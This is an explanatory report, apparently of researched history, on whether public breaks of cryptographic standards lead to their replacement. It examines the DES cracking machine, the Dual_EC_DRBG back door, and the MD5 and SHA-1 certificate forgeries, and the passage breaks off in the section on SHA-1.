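# Do public breaks of security standards lead to their replacement?

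## What a broken security standard is and how its replacement is dated

A security standard is a published specification, or a design that became common without one, that many products rely on for protection. Examples include the rules a web browser uses to encrypt its traffic with a bank and the rules a phone uses to prove its identity to a mobile network. Standards become less secure as computers get faster and mathematicians find shortcuts, and occasionally a researcher breaks one in public. A successor may then take over within a couple of years or after decades, or the old standard may stay in use.

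People disagree about how much a public break contributes to a standard's replacement. Those who publish attacks often argue that nothing else gets a weak standard out of use. Their critics answer that publication helps criminals, and that budgets and deadlines determine when a standard is replaced anyway. The dispute now extends to the safeguards that AI developers build into their systems, which researchers also defeat in public. To make progress on it, we need to know exactly what broke and which two dates to count between.

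### Standard, product and programming error

A specification is a document, and a product is software or a device whose makers followed that document. Makers sometimes introduce programming errors. Heartbleed, a flaw in web encryption that became public in 2014, came from one missing bounds check in versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the Week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014). Makers fix such errors by releasing a corrected version of the product.

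A weakness in the specification itself affects every product that follows it correctly, however carefully the product is programmed. One maker can't fix it alone, because a product that departs from the specification may no longer work with products that follow it. Somebody has to write a new specification or amend the old one, and then everyone has to switch to it. This takes far longer than patching a flaw in a single product, which doesn't require replacing the standard.

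The CVE Program, which gives each publicly known security flaw an identifier, has turned this distinction into a rule. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the test is whether the specification can be used securely. If it can, each faulty implementation gets its own identifier. If no option is secure, one identifier covers all the affected products. If the person assigning identifiers cannot tell, each faulty product should get its own. An older version, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, had much the same test and explicitly applied it to "protocols, or standards".

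The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has issued encryption standards since the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, likewise treats faulty products and faulty standards differently. According to NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), vendors must modify a product that does not conform to a standard, but if NIST finds a technique inadequate, it revises or discontinues the standard itself.

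A broken standard is harder to distinguish from a faulty product when the standard offers several options and only some of them are weak. Under the CVE test, the fault lies with each product that uses a weak option, because the standard also allows a secure one. Yet the weak option will stay in use as long as the standard permits it and makers ship it switched on. The CVE Program partly allows for this. Assigners should treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, though they may make an exception if it is consistently well documented and widely known. Here and below, a default is what a product does when nobody changes its settings.

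### Keys, hashes, certificates and fallback

A **key** is the secret value that lets only the people who know it reverse the encryption. NIST compares it to the combination of a safe.

**Trying every key**, also called brute force, always finds the right one eventually, and the length of the key determines whether the search is short enough to be practical. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would take a little over two years to try every 56-bit key, the length DES uses, and about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key.

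A **hash function** turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, a kind of fingerprint. According to Schneier's *Cryptanalysis of MD5 and SHA*, nobody should be able to work back from the fingerprint to the file, or to find two files with the same fingerprint, which are called a **collision**. Collisions must exist because there are more files than fingerprints, so the protection depends on how much computation it takes to find one. An attacker who can choose both files needs only about 2⁶⁴ attempts against a 128-bit hash, not the 2¹²⁸ its length suggests.

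A **certificate** is the file with which a website proves its identity to a browser. According to Leiden University's *Recent (2014) vulnerabilities in SSL implementations*, it contains the site's name and a signature, among other things. The browser must check that the name matches the site it has reached. A certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, signs a hash of the certificate's contents, so a fault in the hash function can let an attacker forge a site's identity.

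**Negotiation** is the opening exchange in which two machines compare the versions and methods they support and choose one they share. **Fallback** means that a product will use an older standard when the other side asks for it. This keeps old equipment connected, but an attacker who can interfere with the negotiation may be able to make two modern machines use the old standard. Replacing a standard therefore requires both adding the successor to products and switching the old standard off.

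### Three grades of evidence

Cryptographers use "break" in a way that can mislead outsiders. Schneier explains in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* that academics count any attack that takes less work than trying every key, so one that takes 2¹¹⁰ steps breaks a cipher with a 128-bit key. That is 262,144 times fewer steps than brute force, but it would still take the billion-a-second machine about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. An attack may also count even if it needs impossibly large amounts of data or storage. Such a break shows that the cipher falls short of what its designers claimed, which is worth knowing but may be harmless for now.

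This report sorts evidence of a break into three grades. A **theoretical attack** is a break described on paper that nobody has yet carried out. A **public demonstration** is a break that people carry out and show openly without meaning to exploit it. **Criminal use** is the use of a break to get money or secrets, and here it includes spying.

Official scales come close to this. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, describes a scale with three values in *Exploitation*. They are "none", "public PoC" (a public proof of concept, typically code that shows the attack working) and "active", which requires reliable evidence that real attackers are exploiting the flaw. The scale has no separate value for theoretical attacks. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's usual measure of severity, used to have one. In the older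 versions reproduced in CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, the lowest value covers an exploit that does not exist or is "entirely theoretical", and the value above it covers a demonstration that is not practical against deployed systems. The current version runs from "unreported" through "proof-of-concept" to "attacked".

Theoretical breaks of a standard are worth counting, because many cases begin with one. Schneier notes that most breaks of ciphers start as attacks on a deliberately weakened version, such as 8 rounds of DES instead of the full 16, and that researchers extend them to the whole cipher later, maybe years later. A published weakness can therefore be an early warning of an attack on the full cipher, but it may also never lead to one.

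All such scales measure public knowledge. A value of "none" means that nobody has reported an attack, and an intelligence agency that can read a cipher has good reason to keep that secret. The values also become outdated, so CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells users of the three-value scale to put a date on each one.

A half-joking table in *Lifetimes of popular cryptographic hashes*, by the programmer Aurora, shows how the argument over a hash function changes as a break moves up a grade. When researchers find a serious weakness, experts consider a full break inevitable and programmers start to migrate, while amateurs point out that no one has found an actual collision. When someone finds one, the amateurs explain that a simple collision is useless. Once a home computer can produce meaningful collisions, they claim to have known all along. The table is a caricature, but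 it fairly illustrates that a demonstration answers one particular objection and that skeptics usually have another.

### Five dates

"How long did replacement take?" has no answer until someone says from when to when. Five dates cover most of what people have in mind:

- **Weakness published**: the first public description of the theoretical attack.
- **Break demonstrated**: the first time anyone shows the attack working against the full standard.
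- **Successor specified**: the publication of the standard meant to take over.
- **Default changed**: the point at which new or updated products stop using the old standard unless someone tells them to.
- **Residual use below a stated share**: the point at which, say, less than 1% of connections or devices still rely on it.

They need not come in that order. The successor may be on the shelf before anyone finds the weakness.

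Official deprecation is not on the list because a deprecated standard can stay in daily use for years. According to the compliance firm SafeLogic's *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions*, NIST lets users keep using a "deprecated" algorithm if they accept some risk, and forbids use only when an algorithm is "disallowed".

The last two dates also depend on whose use one counts. Certificate authorities stopped issuing certificates with the hash function SHA-1 on 1 January 2017, while NIST's own deadline for giving it up is fourteen years later, on 31 December 2030, as SecurityWeek reported. NIST pointed out when it announced the plan that other approved hash functions were already available, so the delay is not due to the lack of a successor. Part of the delay comes from purchasing. After 2030 the federal government may not buy encryption modules that still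 use SHA-1, and vendors got eight years' notice to submit new ones.

An invented case shows how many different dates could count as the break or the replacement. Suppose shop tills encrypt card payments with a standard called Alder. A mathematician publishes a weakness in Alder in 2001. A committee specifies its successor, Birch, in 2004. In 2009 two students read a live payment on stage. Makers ship tills with Birch as the default from 2011. Alder's share of tills falls below 5% in 2019 and below 1% in 2024.

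| Counting from | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Break demonstrated | Default changed | 2 |
| Successor specified | Default changed | 7 |
| Weakness published | Default changed | 10 |
| Break demonstrated | Use below 5% | 10 |
| Break demonstrated | Use below 1% | 15 |
| Weakness published | Use below 1% | 23 |

Depending on which dates they choose, a till maker can truthfully say that the industry acted within two years and a critic that it took twenty-three. The successor, Birch, arrived five years before the demonstration, so the demonstration can't have prompted its creation, though it may have led people to use it.

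The share can also mislead. One per cent of tills might be those in a few scattered village shops or every till in one large chain. Percentages of connections and percentages of devices can differ widely too, since a few busy machines carry much of the traffic.

### Why "after" is not "because"

A list of cases drawn up from memory is biased towards demonstrations that seem to have worked. The cases people can name are mostly those in which a dramatic break came before a replacement. People are less likely to retell cases in which everyone ignored a demonstration or a committee retired a standard on schedule. The Alder story fits this pattern, since the students broke the standard in 2009 and the default changed in 2011, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting them with the change.

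The successor in this example had already existed for five years, and till makers may have planned all along to switch in 2011 to fit their usual product cycle. Suppose also that a gang used the weakness to steal card numbers in 2010, and that the card companies had decided in 2008 to require Birch by 2011. Either event could explain the change without the students' demonstration. The new default is not a rival explanation in the same way, because the demonstration may have had its effect through that default.

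A real transition can have several causes. In a conference presentation on the US government's move away from algorithms with only 80 bits of strength, Roginsky attributed the move to the break of DES "long ago", attacks on SHA-1's collision resistance, and progress in factoring large numbers, whose difficulty protects another family of ciphers. NIST had first announced the plans in 2005, and a major change was still to come at the end of 2015. The list doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Faster computers would eventually have forced the move even if researchers had found no better attacks, and NIST tells agencies to plan for both "algorithm breaks" and "more powerful computing techniques".

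Proof is out of reach here, as no one can rerun history without the demonstration. Three comparisons can still narrow things down.

**Usage before and after the event.** If Alder's share fell from 90% of tills in 2005 to 70% in 2009, it was already losing 5 points a year and would have reached 50% in 2013 on that trend. If its actual share in 2013 was 50%, the demonstration made no visible difference. If it was 30%, something sped up the decline, which could have been the students, the gang or the card companies. But a steeper fall in the middle may need no special cause, because new technology often spreads slowly, then fast, then slowly again. A drop within weeks of a demonstration is much harder to explain by a product cycle than a drop within three years, so finer data are better.

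**Standards broken but kept.** A standard that stays in use after a public break is evidence that demonstrations alone are not enough to get it replaced. That evidence is strong if the attack plainly works against the use in question and weak if it does no damage there. A possible example is git, the system programmers use to track changes to their code. According to Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions*, git's developers kept SHA-1 because they believed that a collision alone would not let an attacker harm git's users, although nobody had written a proof of that.

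**Standards replaced without a break.** These cases show how much standards change even when nobody has publicly broken them. The US National Security Agency published the first version of SHA in 1993 and altered it in 1995, producing SHA-1. No public attack had prompted the change; Schneier recounts that the agency cited a weakness it refused to describe. NIST's draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) proposes a schedule for retiring the 224-bit hash functions alongside SHA-1, though finding a collision in a sound 224-bit hash would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far beyond any existing computer.

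Cases of this last sort are rarely clear-cut, however. When NIST opened its competition for a new hash function, SHA-3, in 2007, it had no specific reason to expect a practical attack on the existing SHA-2 family, as Aurora notes. But in 2004 a Chinese team had found collisions in several older hash functions, including MD5. A break of one standard may hasten the search for a successor to a related one, and counting SHA-3 as a "no break" case would obscure that.

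## What a working attack adds to a published argument: DES and Dual_EC_DRBG

Critics explained how to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, the year the US government adopted it, but nobody publicly demonstrated the kind of machine they described until 1998. That 21-year gap makes DES a good case for working out what a demonstration adds to a published argument. Critics also published an argument against Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number standard, but outsiders had no way to turn that argument into a demonstration.

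### The dispute over 56 bits

DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key. Accounts differ on why the key is so short. Landau (2000), in *Standing the Test of Time*, reports that IBM, which designed the cipher, first planned a 64-bit key and said it used eight of the bits for error checking. Landau also reports persistent rumours that the National Security Agency (NSA) had pressed for the cut. Schneier, in *The Legacy of DES*, states as fact that the agency cut the key by more than half.

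Critics objected at once that faster computers would soon make it possible to try every key. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, answered that the key was long enough for the standard's expected life and promised to review the standard every five years. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history of the cipher, this did not satisfy the critics, who said that data can stay sensitive for more than five years and that DES would be very hard to change once it was in wide use. The bureau also knew, though it didn't stress this in public, that running DES three times on the same data would lengthen the key to 112 or 168 bits. The idea for a stopgap successor, Triple DES, therefore existed from the start.

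The critics soon estimated what the attack would cost. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, first guessed that a machine that could find a DES key in a week would cost $650 million. He and Martin Hellman then designed one that would cost $20 million and take a day, as Diffie recalled in *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998). Its million chips would each test one key per microsecond. Together they would test 10¹² keys a second and get through all 2⁵⁶ keys in 20 hours.

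In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research, a telephone-equipment laboratory, published what Diffie considered the most solid estimate yet of the cost of a machine to find DES keys. Wiener specified everything from the chips to the cabinets, using his company's standard design techniques. A machine costing about a million dollars would find a key in three and a half hours on average, and he remarked that a director at his company could have hidden the cost in a budget. That year NIST reaffirmed DES for another five years and said it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review, in 1998.

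Mathematicians meanwhile found shortcuts that beat brute force on paper. Landau reports that in 1994 one of them, linear cryptanalysis, recovered a DES key in fifty days on twelve workstations. But it needed about 2⁴³ blocks of text together with their encrypted versions, or some 70 terabytes under a single key. An eavesdropper who already has that much unencrypted text has little reason to attack the cipher. Landau treats the shortcuts as largely theoretical threats to DES, and notes that trying every key was considerably easier in practice. The 1994 break showed that the method worked, but gave banks no information about the thieves they were likely to face.

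### A break that officials cited as evidence of strength

In 1997 RSA Data Security, a company that opposed US limits on exporting encryption, offered a prize for finding the key to a message encrypted with DES. Volunteers pooled their computers over the internet and found it in five months, after searching a quarter of the possible keys. When RSA repeated the contest in 1998, the winners took 39 days, even though they searched 85% of the keys.

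Both sides of a political argument used these working breaks of the full standard. Congress was debating whether to lift export controls on encryption, and the government wanted encryption products to include a way for the authorities to recover keys. In June 1997 Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told a House committee that his bureau had neither the computers nor the technology to read encrypted messages in time to help. William Crowell, deputy director of the NSA, cited the contest in support. He said that 78,000 computers had taken 96 days to break one message, and that breaking one with a 64-bit key the same way would have taken 7,000 years.

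Crowell's second figure is wrong by his own premises. Eight extra bits multiply the work by 256, and 256 times 96 days is 67 years. The volunteers had been lucky to find the key after trying a quarter of the possibilities, but even trying every 64-bit key would take about 270 years. *Cracking DES* (1999), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, reprints the testimony and recounts that the committee then replaced the text of the bill to lift the controls with text that had the opposite aim. In March 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee much the same as Freeh had, this time citing 14,000 computers and four months.

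EFF objected that all these estimates assumed ordinary computers, which test DES keys much more slowly than chips built only for that job. The group conceded that some of the testimony may have been literally true, but called it deceptive.

NIST responded more soberly to the first contest, which produced the first practical break of DES, but it barely changed its advice. It told federal agencies that DES, properly used, was still adequate for many purposes, and that those who needed more security could use Triple DES. Opponents of reform could also cite a statistic from the contest.

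### The machine of July 1998

EFF decided to build the special-purpose machine. It wrote that Wiener's paper "should have been enough", but that many people "will not believe a truth until they can see it". EFF wanted to show that officials were misinforming Congress, through ignorance or on purpose, and it published the complete design so that other teams could check and copy it.

EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives the budget as about $210,000, including $130,000 for materials. The core team had fewer than ten members, none of them full-time, and volunteers wrote the software. An ordinary PC assigned ranges of keys to about 1,500 custom chips, with a total of about 37,000 search units that each tested 2.5 million keys a second. The chips eliminated nearly all the wrong keys and returned the few plausible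 candidates to the PC for further checking.

The machine started on RSA's latest contest message at nine in the morning on 13 July 1998 and found the key 56 hours later. That was quicker than its builders could normally expect:

- A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible values.
- At 9 × 10¹⁰ keys a second, trying all of them takes about 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days.
- On average the right key turns up halfway through, after 4.6 days.
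- In the contest it turned up after 24.8% of the keys.

Doubling the spending on hardware roughly halves the search time, which allows a rough check on the congressional testimony. When Freeh asked what a $3 million computer could do, Crowell said it would take 7,000 years to find a 64-bit key. Fourteen EFF machines, at a total cost of about $3 million, would take about twelve weeks on average if someone could adapt them to a 64-bit cipher as easy to test as DES. But EFF itself cautioned that nobody would know which 64-bit ciphers were crackable until people had tried.

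Besides winning contests, the machine found the keys to encrypted Word, Excel and email files that Schneier had prepared as test problems. Its operators knew only which program had created each file.

In January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs won the next contest in 22 hours and 15 minutes. They were testing 245 billion keys a second when they found the key, according to the web page for EFF's *Cracking DES*. If the machine ran at its July speed, it supplied more than a third of that total, and each PC averaged about 1.5 million keys a second, less than one of the machine's 37,000 search units.

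The DES-cracking machine of July 1998 did not improve on the price of the design Wiener had published five years earlier. His design would have tested four to seven times as many keys per dollar, depending on whether one counts development costs. Schneier (1998), in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review*, called the old cost predictions "dead-on accurate" and said the real news was how long the government had been denying that such machines were possible.

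Diffie also pointed out that a machine in a single cabinet can be used in secret, whereas the internet contests needed tens of thousands of volunteers, so no spy or thief could use their method on real messages. Readers of Wiener's paper could have worked that out too, but the people who ran banks had apparently not been reading it. Kawika Daguio of the American Bankers Association said that chief executives all over the country were now calling their security officers, according to CBS News' *Secret Code Quickly Cracked*. He also found it "disquieting" that anyone would attack such a widely used standard.

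### What NIST changed, and what it had already started

In its September reply, *Cryptography Standards and Infrastructures for the Twenty-First Century* (1998), NIST accepted that a single determined attacker could apparently build such a machine. It added that this might not be a significant threat in some cases, and suggested that organisations "may wish to consider" moving to Triple DES.

NIST had taken a much firmer position by 15 January 1999, when it published a draft revision of the standard. The joint run took place four days later, so it can't have prompted the draft. In *Enhancements To Data Encryption And Digital Signature Federal Standards* (1999), NIST told agencies to use Triple DES in new systems and to plan a transition for old ones, because it could "no longer support the use of the DES for many applications". The final text, in NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information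 Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999), allowed single DES only in legacy systems and cited the recent hardware attack.

NIST named EFF's demonstration in the standard itself, which is unusually direct evidence of influence. Still, DES was already due for review in December 1998, and a banking standards committee had already drafted the Triple DES specification, so NIST would probably have approved Triple DES at about that time anyway. Its decision to confine single DES to old systems is harder to explain without EFF's machine, because its advice after the first contest had been mild.

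The machine did not bring about the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the long-term successor to DES. NIST announced the AES project on 2 January 1997, before anyone had won an RSA contest, because it knew that DES was nearing the end of its life. It called for candidates in September 1997, and the deadline for entries passed a month before EFF's machine ran. The machine does not seem to have hurried the work either. Schneier wrote in December 1998 that NIST could take its time because there was no emergency, and he expected a winner in 2000. NIST chose Rijndael, a Belgian design, in that year.

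| Event | Date | Distance from EFF's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman publish their estimate | June 1977 | 21 years before |
| NIST announces the AES project | 2 January 1997 | 18 months before |
| EFF's machine finds a key | 15 July 1998 | |
| NIST's limit on single DES takes effect | 25 March 2000 | 20 months after |
| US government approves AES | November 2001 | 3 years 4 months after |
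| US government withdraws DES | 19 May 2005 | 6 years 10 months after |
| NIST's permission for Triple DES ends | end of 2023 | 25 years after |

NIST withdrew DES because it no longer gave the security that federal information needed, according to *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46–3* (2005). That had been true for at least seven years. DES survived as a component of Triple DES, which runs it three times, as eWeek's *DES Defies Demise* pointed out when NIST first proposed the withdrawal. Triple DES lasted until 2016, when researchers exploited its short blocks in web traffic. NIST restricted it the next year and later set the 2023 end date, as TechTarget's *What is Triple DES and why is it disallowed?* recounts.

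Figures on the use of DES are patchy. A count from December 1997 found it in 466 American and 281 foreign encryption products, between a third and a half of the market. Around 2000, according to NIST, the American financial industry still depended "almost entirely" on DES to encrypt transactions. The first figure counts products and the second describes one industry, so they don't show when DES fell below any given share of traffic, but they do show that its main users still relied on it well after the machine had run.

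Export policy may have helped DES spread. In 1996 an expert panel urged the government to let companies export 56-bit DES freely, but Landau notes that the government agreed only after EFF had shown how easily DES could be broken. Companies could then more easily sell abroad a cipher that NIST was telling federal agencies to move away from.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a back door nobody could demonstrate

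Encryption programs make their keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG was one of several methods NIST had approved for generating these numbers. It relies on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, whose values were published in the standard. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but recovering that number from the result is infeasible at the sizes the standard used.

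The generator holds a secret number s and repeats two steps. It computes the point sQ and outputs most of that point's x-coordinate. Then it computes sP and takes that point's x-coordinate as the new s.

Suppose an attacker knows a number d for which P = dQ. After seeing one output, the attacker tries all 65,536 values of the 16 bits that the generator held back and gets a short list of candidates for sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives dsQ, which equals sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret. The following output shows which candidate was right, and the attacker can then predict every number the generator produces.

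Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the two points could have picked d first and calculated P from Q. They did not claim that anyone had done this, and they had no way to find out. Anybody can make a new pair of points with a known d and show the attack working on that pair, but this proves only that a back door is possible. To show the attack working on the official points, an outsider would have to solve the problem whose difficulty makes elliptic-curve cryptography secure.

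Dual_EC_DRBG was still a NIST standard in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had indeed planted a back door in it. NIST advised against using the generator that year and later removed it from the standard, although the mathematical argument against it had not changed since 2007.

### Does a demonstration work by ending deniability?

One possible explanation for both cases is that a weak standard survives as long as its defenders can plausibly deny the weakness, and a working attack makes that denial implausible. This fits DES fairly well. Officials presented the 1997 break as a sign of strength, and NIST's advice barely changed. They couldn't do the same with a $210,000 DES-cracking machine, and NIST's advice changed within months, even though the machine was a less efficient version of a design that was publicly available in 1993.

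Dual_EC_DRBG also fits this explanation, although internal documents ended the deniability there, not a demonstration. Building a machine settled the dispute over DES because the denial was about what a machine could do. No outsider's experiment could settle the doubt over Dual_EC_DRBG, which was about what somebody secretly knew. If the explanation is right, a demonstration is only one way to end deniability, and it doesn't work against a denial about knowledge or intent.

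This evidence has limits. The denials about DES came from the FBI and the Justice Department, while NIST, which controlled the standard, had started work on a replacement before anyone won a contest to break DES. The 1998 machine also differed from the 1997 volunteer effort in cost and secrecy, so NIST may simply have been responding to a more serious threat. Dual_EC_DRBG was easy to abandon because other approved generators were already available, and the leak had caused a scandal that put NIST's own reputation at risk.

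The explanation is weakest for the period after the official advice changed. By 1999 no one in authority still defended single DES for new systems, yet banks kept using it because they had already bought the equipment. Diffie had predicted in 1998 that even the most convincing argument against DES would not outweigh the investment in it, and that people would persuade themselves it was adequate for their needs.

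## From theoretical collision to forged certificate: MD5 and SHA-1

Hash functions give a closer test than DES of what a demonstration adds, because surveys counted how many websites relied on them before and after each break. Certificate authorities signed websites' certificates using MD5 and, later, SHA-1. After a team presented a forged MD5 certificate in December 2008, the authority involved stopped using MD5 within hours. By contrast, nearly all public websites had stopped using SHA-1 before anyone produced a collision.

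### How a collision moves a signature

A certificate authority signs only a hash of a certificate's contents, such as the site's name, public key and validity dates, so the signature is also valid on any other certificate with the same hash. An attacker with two such certificates, one harmless and one harmful, can ask the authority to sign the harmless one and then copy the signature onto the other, which the authority has never seen.

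The attacker has to build the two certificates together. To reuse the signature on a bank's existing certificate, the attacker would have to match a hash that is already fixed, which takes about 2¹²⁸ random attempts with MD5. In *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) therefore told owners of MD5 certificates that they needed to do nothing. The certificate authorities had to act. An authority that stops signing with a weak hash function prevents new forgeries even while its old certificates remain in use.

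Finding a collision by chance is much easier than matching a fixed hash, because each new file can match any of the earlier ones. After n attempts there are about n²/2 pairs of files. With a hash of k bits, each pair has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of matching, so a match becomes likely once n reaches roughly 2 to the power k/2. That is 2⁶⁴ attempts for MD5, which produces 128-bit hashes, and 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1, which produces 160-bit hashes.

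The first public collision for SHA-1, in 2017, took about 2⁶³ computations, according to TechCrunch's *Security researchers announce first practical SHA-1 collision attack* (2017). That is about 131,000 times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ needed for a brute-force search. The researchers estimated that a brute-force search would take 12 million years on one graphics processor and their attack 110 years, a ratio of about 109,000. Renting the machines for the attack would have cost about $110,000, as TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* reports.

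Finding an MD5 collision by brute force would take twice those 2⁶³ computations. A well-funded team could therefore have found one by 2017 even if nobody had discovered a flaw in MD5. The flaws that were found let a smartphone produce a collision in 30 seconds, according to a poster by Stevens, Karpman and colleagues.

### Warnings about MD5, and the obstacles that remained

The cryptographer Ronald Rivest announced MD5 in 1991, and others pointed out design weaknesses two years later. According to Comodo (2009), a certificate company that did not use MD5, the first warning that attackers might compromise the algorithm came in 1996. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang presented actual collisions at a conference in Santa Barbara.

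Wang's method produced two short blocks of random-looking data that an attacker could insert into two otherwise identical files. This was of limited use to a forger because the files had to be the same up to the inserted blocks, and a certificate contains the site's name near the beginning. In 2005 Arjen Lenstra, Benne de Weger and Wang hid the blocks inside the public key, which looks random anyway, to make two certificates with the same hash. But both certificates named the same owner, so a fraudster could do little with them.

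Marc Stevens removed that restriction in his 2007 master's thesis. His **chosen-prefix collision** lets the two files begin with any text the attacker likes, so the two certificates can carry different names. To get a real authority's signature, a forger still had to predict the serial number and validity dates before starting the computation, because the authority fills them in and they come before the collision blocks. Experts thought this was hard. The certificates in Stevens's example also used unusually long keys that some authorities would not accept.

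An authority that kept using MD5 could therefore point to a real remaining obstacle after each of these papers, though each paper removed one.

### A forged certificate authority for $657

In July 2008 Sotirov and six others, including Stevens and Lenstra, set out to forge a certificate using a real authority's signature. They collected more than 100,000 certificates from the web, about 30,000 of them from authorities that the Firefox browser trusted. About 9,000 of these 30,000 used MD5, and 97% of them came from RapidSSL, a brand that VeriSign sold to very small businesses.

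RapidSSL turned out to be predictable. Its automated system issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the last button, so the team could choose the validity dates to the second. It also numbered certificates consecutively, and it sold between 800 and 1,000 from Thursday night to Sunday night. The attack then went as follows:

1. On Thursday night the team bought a certificate to see the current serial number.
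2. They picked a number about 1,000 higher as the target for Sunday night.
3. A cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles spent about 18 hours on the first stage of a collision for a certificate with that number and time, and a high-end quad-core PC finished it in 3 to 10 hours.
4. On Sunday night they bought certificates until the counter stood just below the target.
5. At the chosen second they requested the certificate they had prepared.

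They failed on three weekends, either because their timing was off by a second or because another customer took the number. The fourth attempt worked on 3 November. They had spent only $657 on certificates, because RapidSSL let customers reissue each $45 purchase up to 20 times for free.

The forged certificate was for an intermediate certificate authority, so its holder could have signed certificates for any website. All common browsers would have accepted these certificates, allowing the holder to impersonate any site, including those whose own certificates used a stronger hash function. The team backdated the forgery so that it had expired in 2004, kept its private key secret and withheld the details of their improved method until the following March.

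The collision took a little over 2⁵¹ MD5 computations in total, between 4,000 and 8,000 times fewer than finding one by chance would require. This was modest compared with the work done by the EFF machine that broke DES, and most of the ingenuity went into the ordering system.

### What four hours measured

The team presented the result in Berlin on 30 December 2008. VeriSign switched RapidSSL to SHA-1 four hours later, according to its marketing vice-president, Tim Callan, in IT World Canada's *Rogue SSL certificate exploit puts VeriSign on the spot*. A faster response to a break of a standard is hard to find, and this one seems to be very strong evidence that demonstrating a break leads to replacement.

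But VeriSign also said that it had long been phasing out MD5 and would have finished by the end of January 2009. The network engineer Eric Rescorla reproduced the company's statement the same day in a mailing-list thread on the attack (Rescorla (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*). If the statement is accurate, the demonstration brought the switch forward by about a month, as Dark Reading's *SSL Crisis Averted* also reported. The claim deserves some caution because VeriSign had an obvious interest in making it that day, but the company had clearly done most of the preparation, since it was able to switch in four hours.

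The forged certificate probably did no more to move the industry as a whole off MD5 than the previous four years of published collisions. According to The Register's *Weak sigs found on one in seven SSL sites* (2009), only about 14% of valid certificates, or 135,000, used MD5 in December 2008, and RapidSSL had issued 128,000 of them. Most authorities had already adopted SHA-1, either because of the papers or because it was the newer standard. The remaining question is why RapidSSL, a large issuer, kept using MD5 and then dropped it so quickly.

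VeriSign probably delayed because it had little to lose by waiting. Engineering difficulty can't explain the delay, since other VeriSign brands already used SHA-1 and customers with existing certificates didn't have to do anything. A forged certificate could have harmed visitors to any website, with no special harm to RapidSSL's customers. The papers had described a weakness in MD5, which six issuers used at the time, and nobody had shown that RapidSSL in particular could be the source of a forgery until the Berlin demonstration produced a certificate with its name on it.

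VeriSign stopped using MD5 without accepting the argument against it. Callan maintained that MD5 "is not a failed algorithm" and that the researchers had needed to combine several clever attacks. Paul Kocher, who helped design the encryption that browsers used, called it "incompetent" to keep using a broken algorithm. The earlier explanation of DES, that a working attack ends deniability, applies only partly here, because VeriSign could still dispute how weak MD5 was even though it could no longer claim that its own certificate issuing was safe.

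### Old certificates, and Flame

Browsers took much longer to reject MD5 certificates than VeriSign took to stop issuing them. In February 2009, the developers of Google's browser measured how many users would notice if they blocked these certificates. Chromium's *MD5 Certificate Statistics* (2009) reports that they appeared in 2.23% of secure connections but 6.1% of browsing sessions, which the developers considered too many. They suggested first blocking MD5 only for intermediate authorities, which would affect about one session in 10,000 and still make the attack much harder.

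Most of the old MD5 certificates expired. Netcraft's *Governments and banks still using weak MD5-signed SSL certificates* (2012) found 1,123 of them in August 2012, less than 1% of the number in December 2008. The newest dated from 30 December 2008, the day of the presentation in Berlin. Apple had stopped accepting MD5 certificates on phones in 2011, and Chrome later began to warn about them. Even without any action by browsers, the last would have expired by March 2014.

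Certificates used outside the web also relied on MD5. In May 2012 security companies discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Its makers had used a chosen-prefix collision to forge a certificate in Microsoft's name, so Windows computers accepted Flame as an official update. The signature came from a Microsoft licensing service that still used MD5 more than three years after Microsoft had published an advisory about the Berlin attack. Stevens later examined the forged certificate and concluded that its makers had developed a collision method different from the published ones.

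By the grades of evidence used here, MD5 had then gone from theoretical attack to public demonstration to use by spies. Flame's makers can't have learned everything from published work, since they had their own method. Microsoft had kept using MD5 in its licensing service even though it knew about the demonstration, had its own cryptographers and presumably could have switched as easily as VeriSign switched RapidSSL. It blocked the certificates within days once the forgery was in its own name.

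### SHA-1: eight years of advice, then a deadline

VeriSign had moved RapidSSL to SHA-1, which already had a theoretical break. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues had described a way to find SHA-1 collisions in 2⁶⁹ computations, about 2,000 times fewer than a brute-force search needs. Sotirov and colleagues warned at the end of 2008 that SHA-1 would probably follow MD5, and that its replacement "has not really taken off yet". Its successor, the SHA-2 family of hash functions, had existed since 2001.

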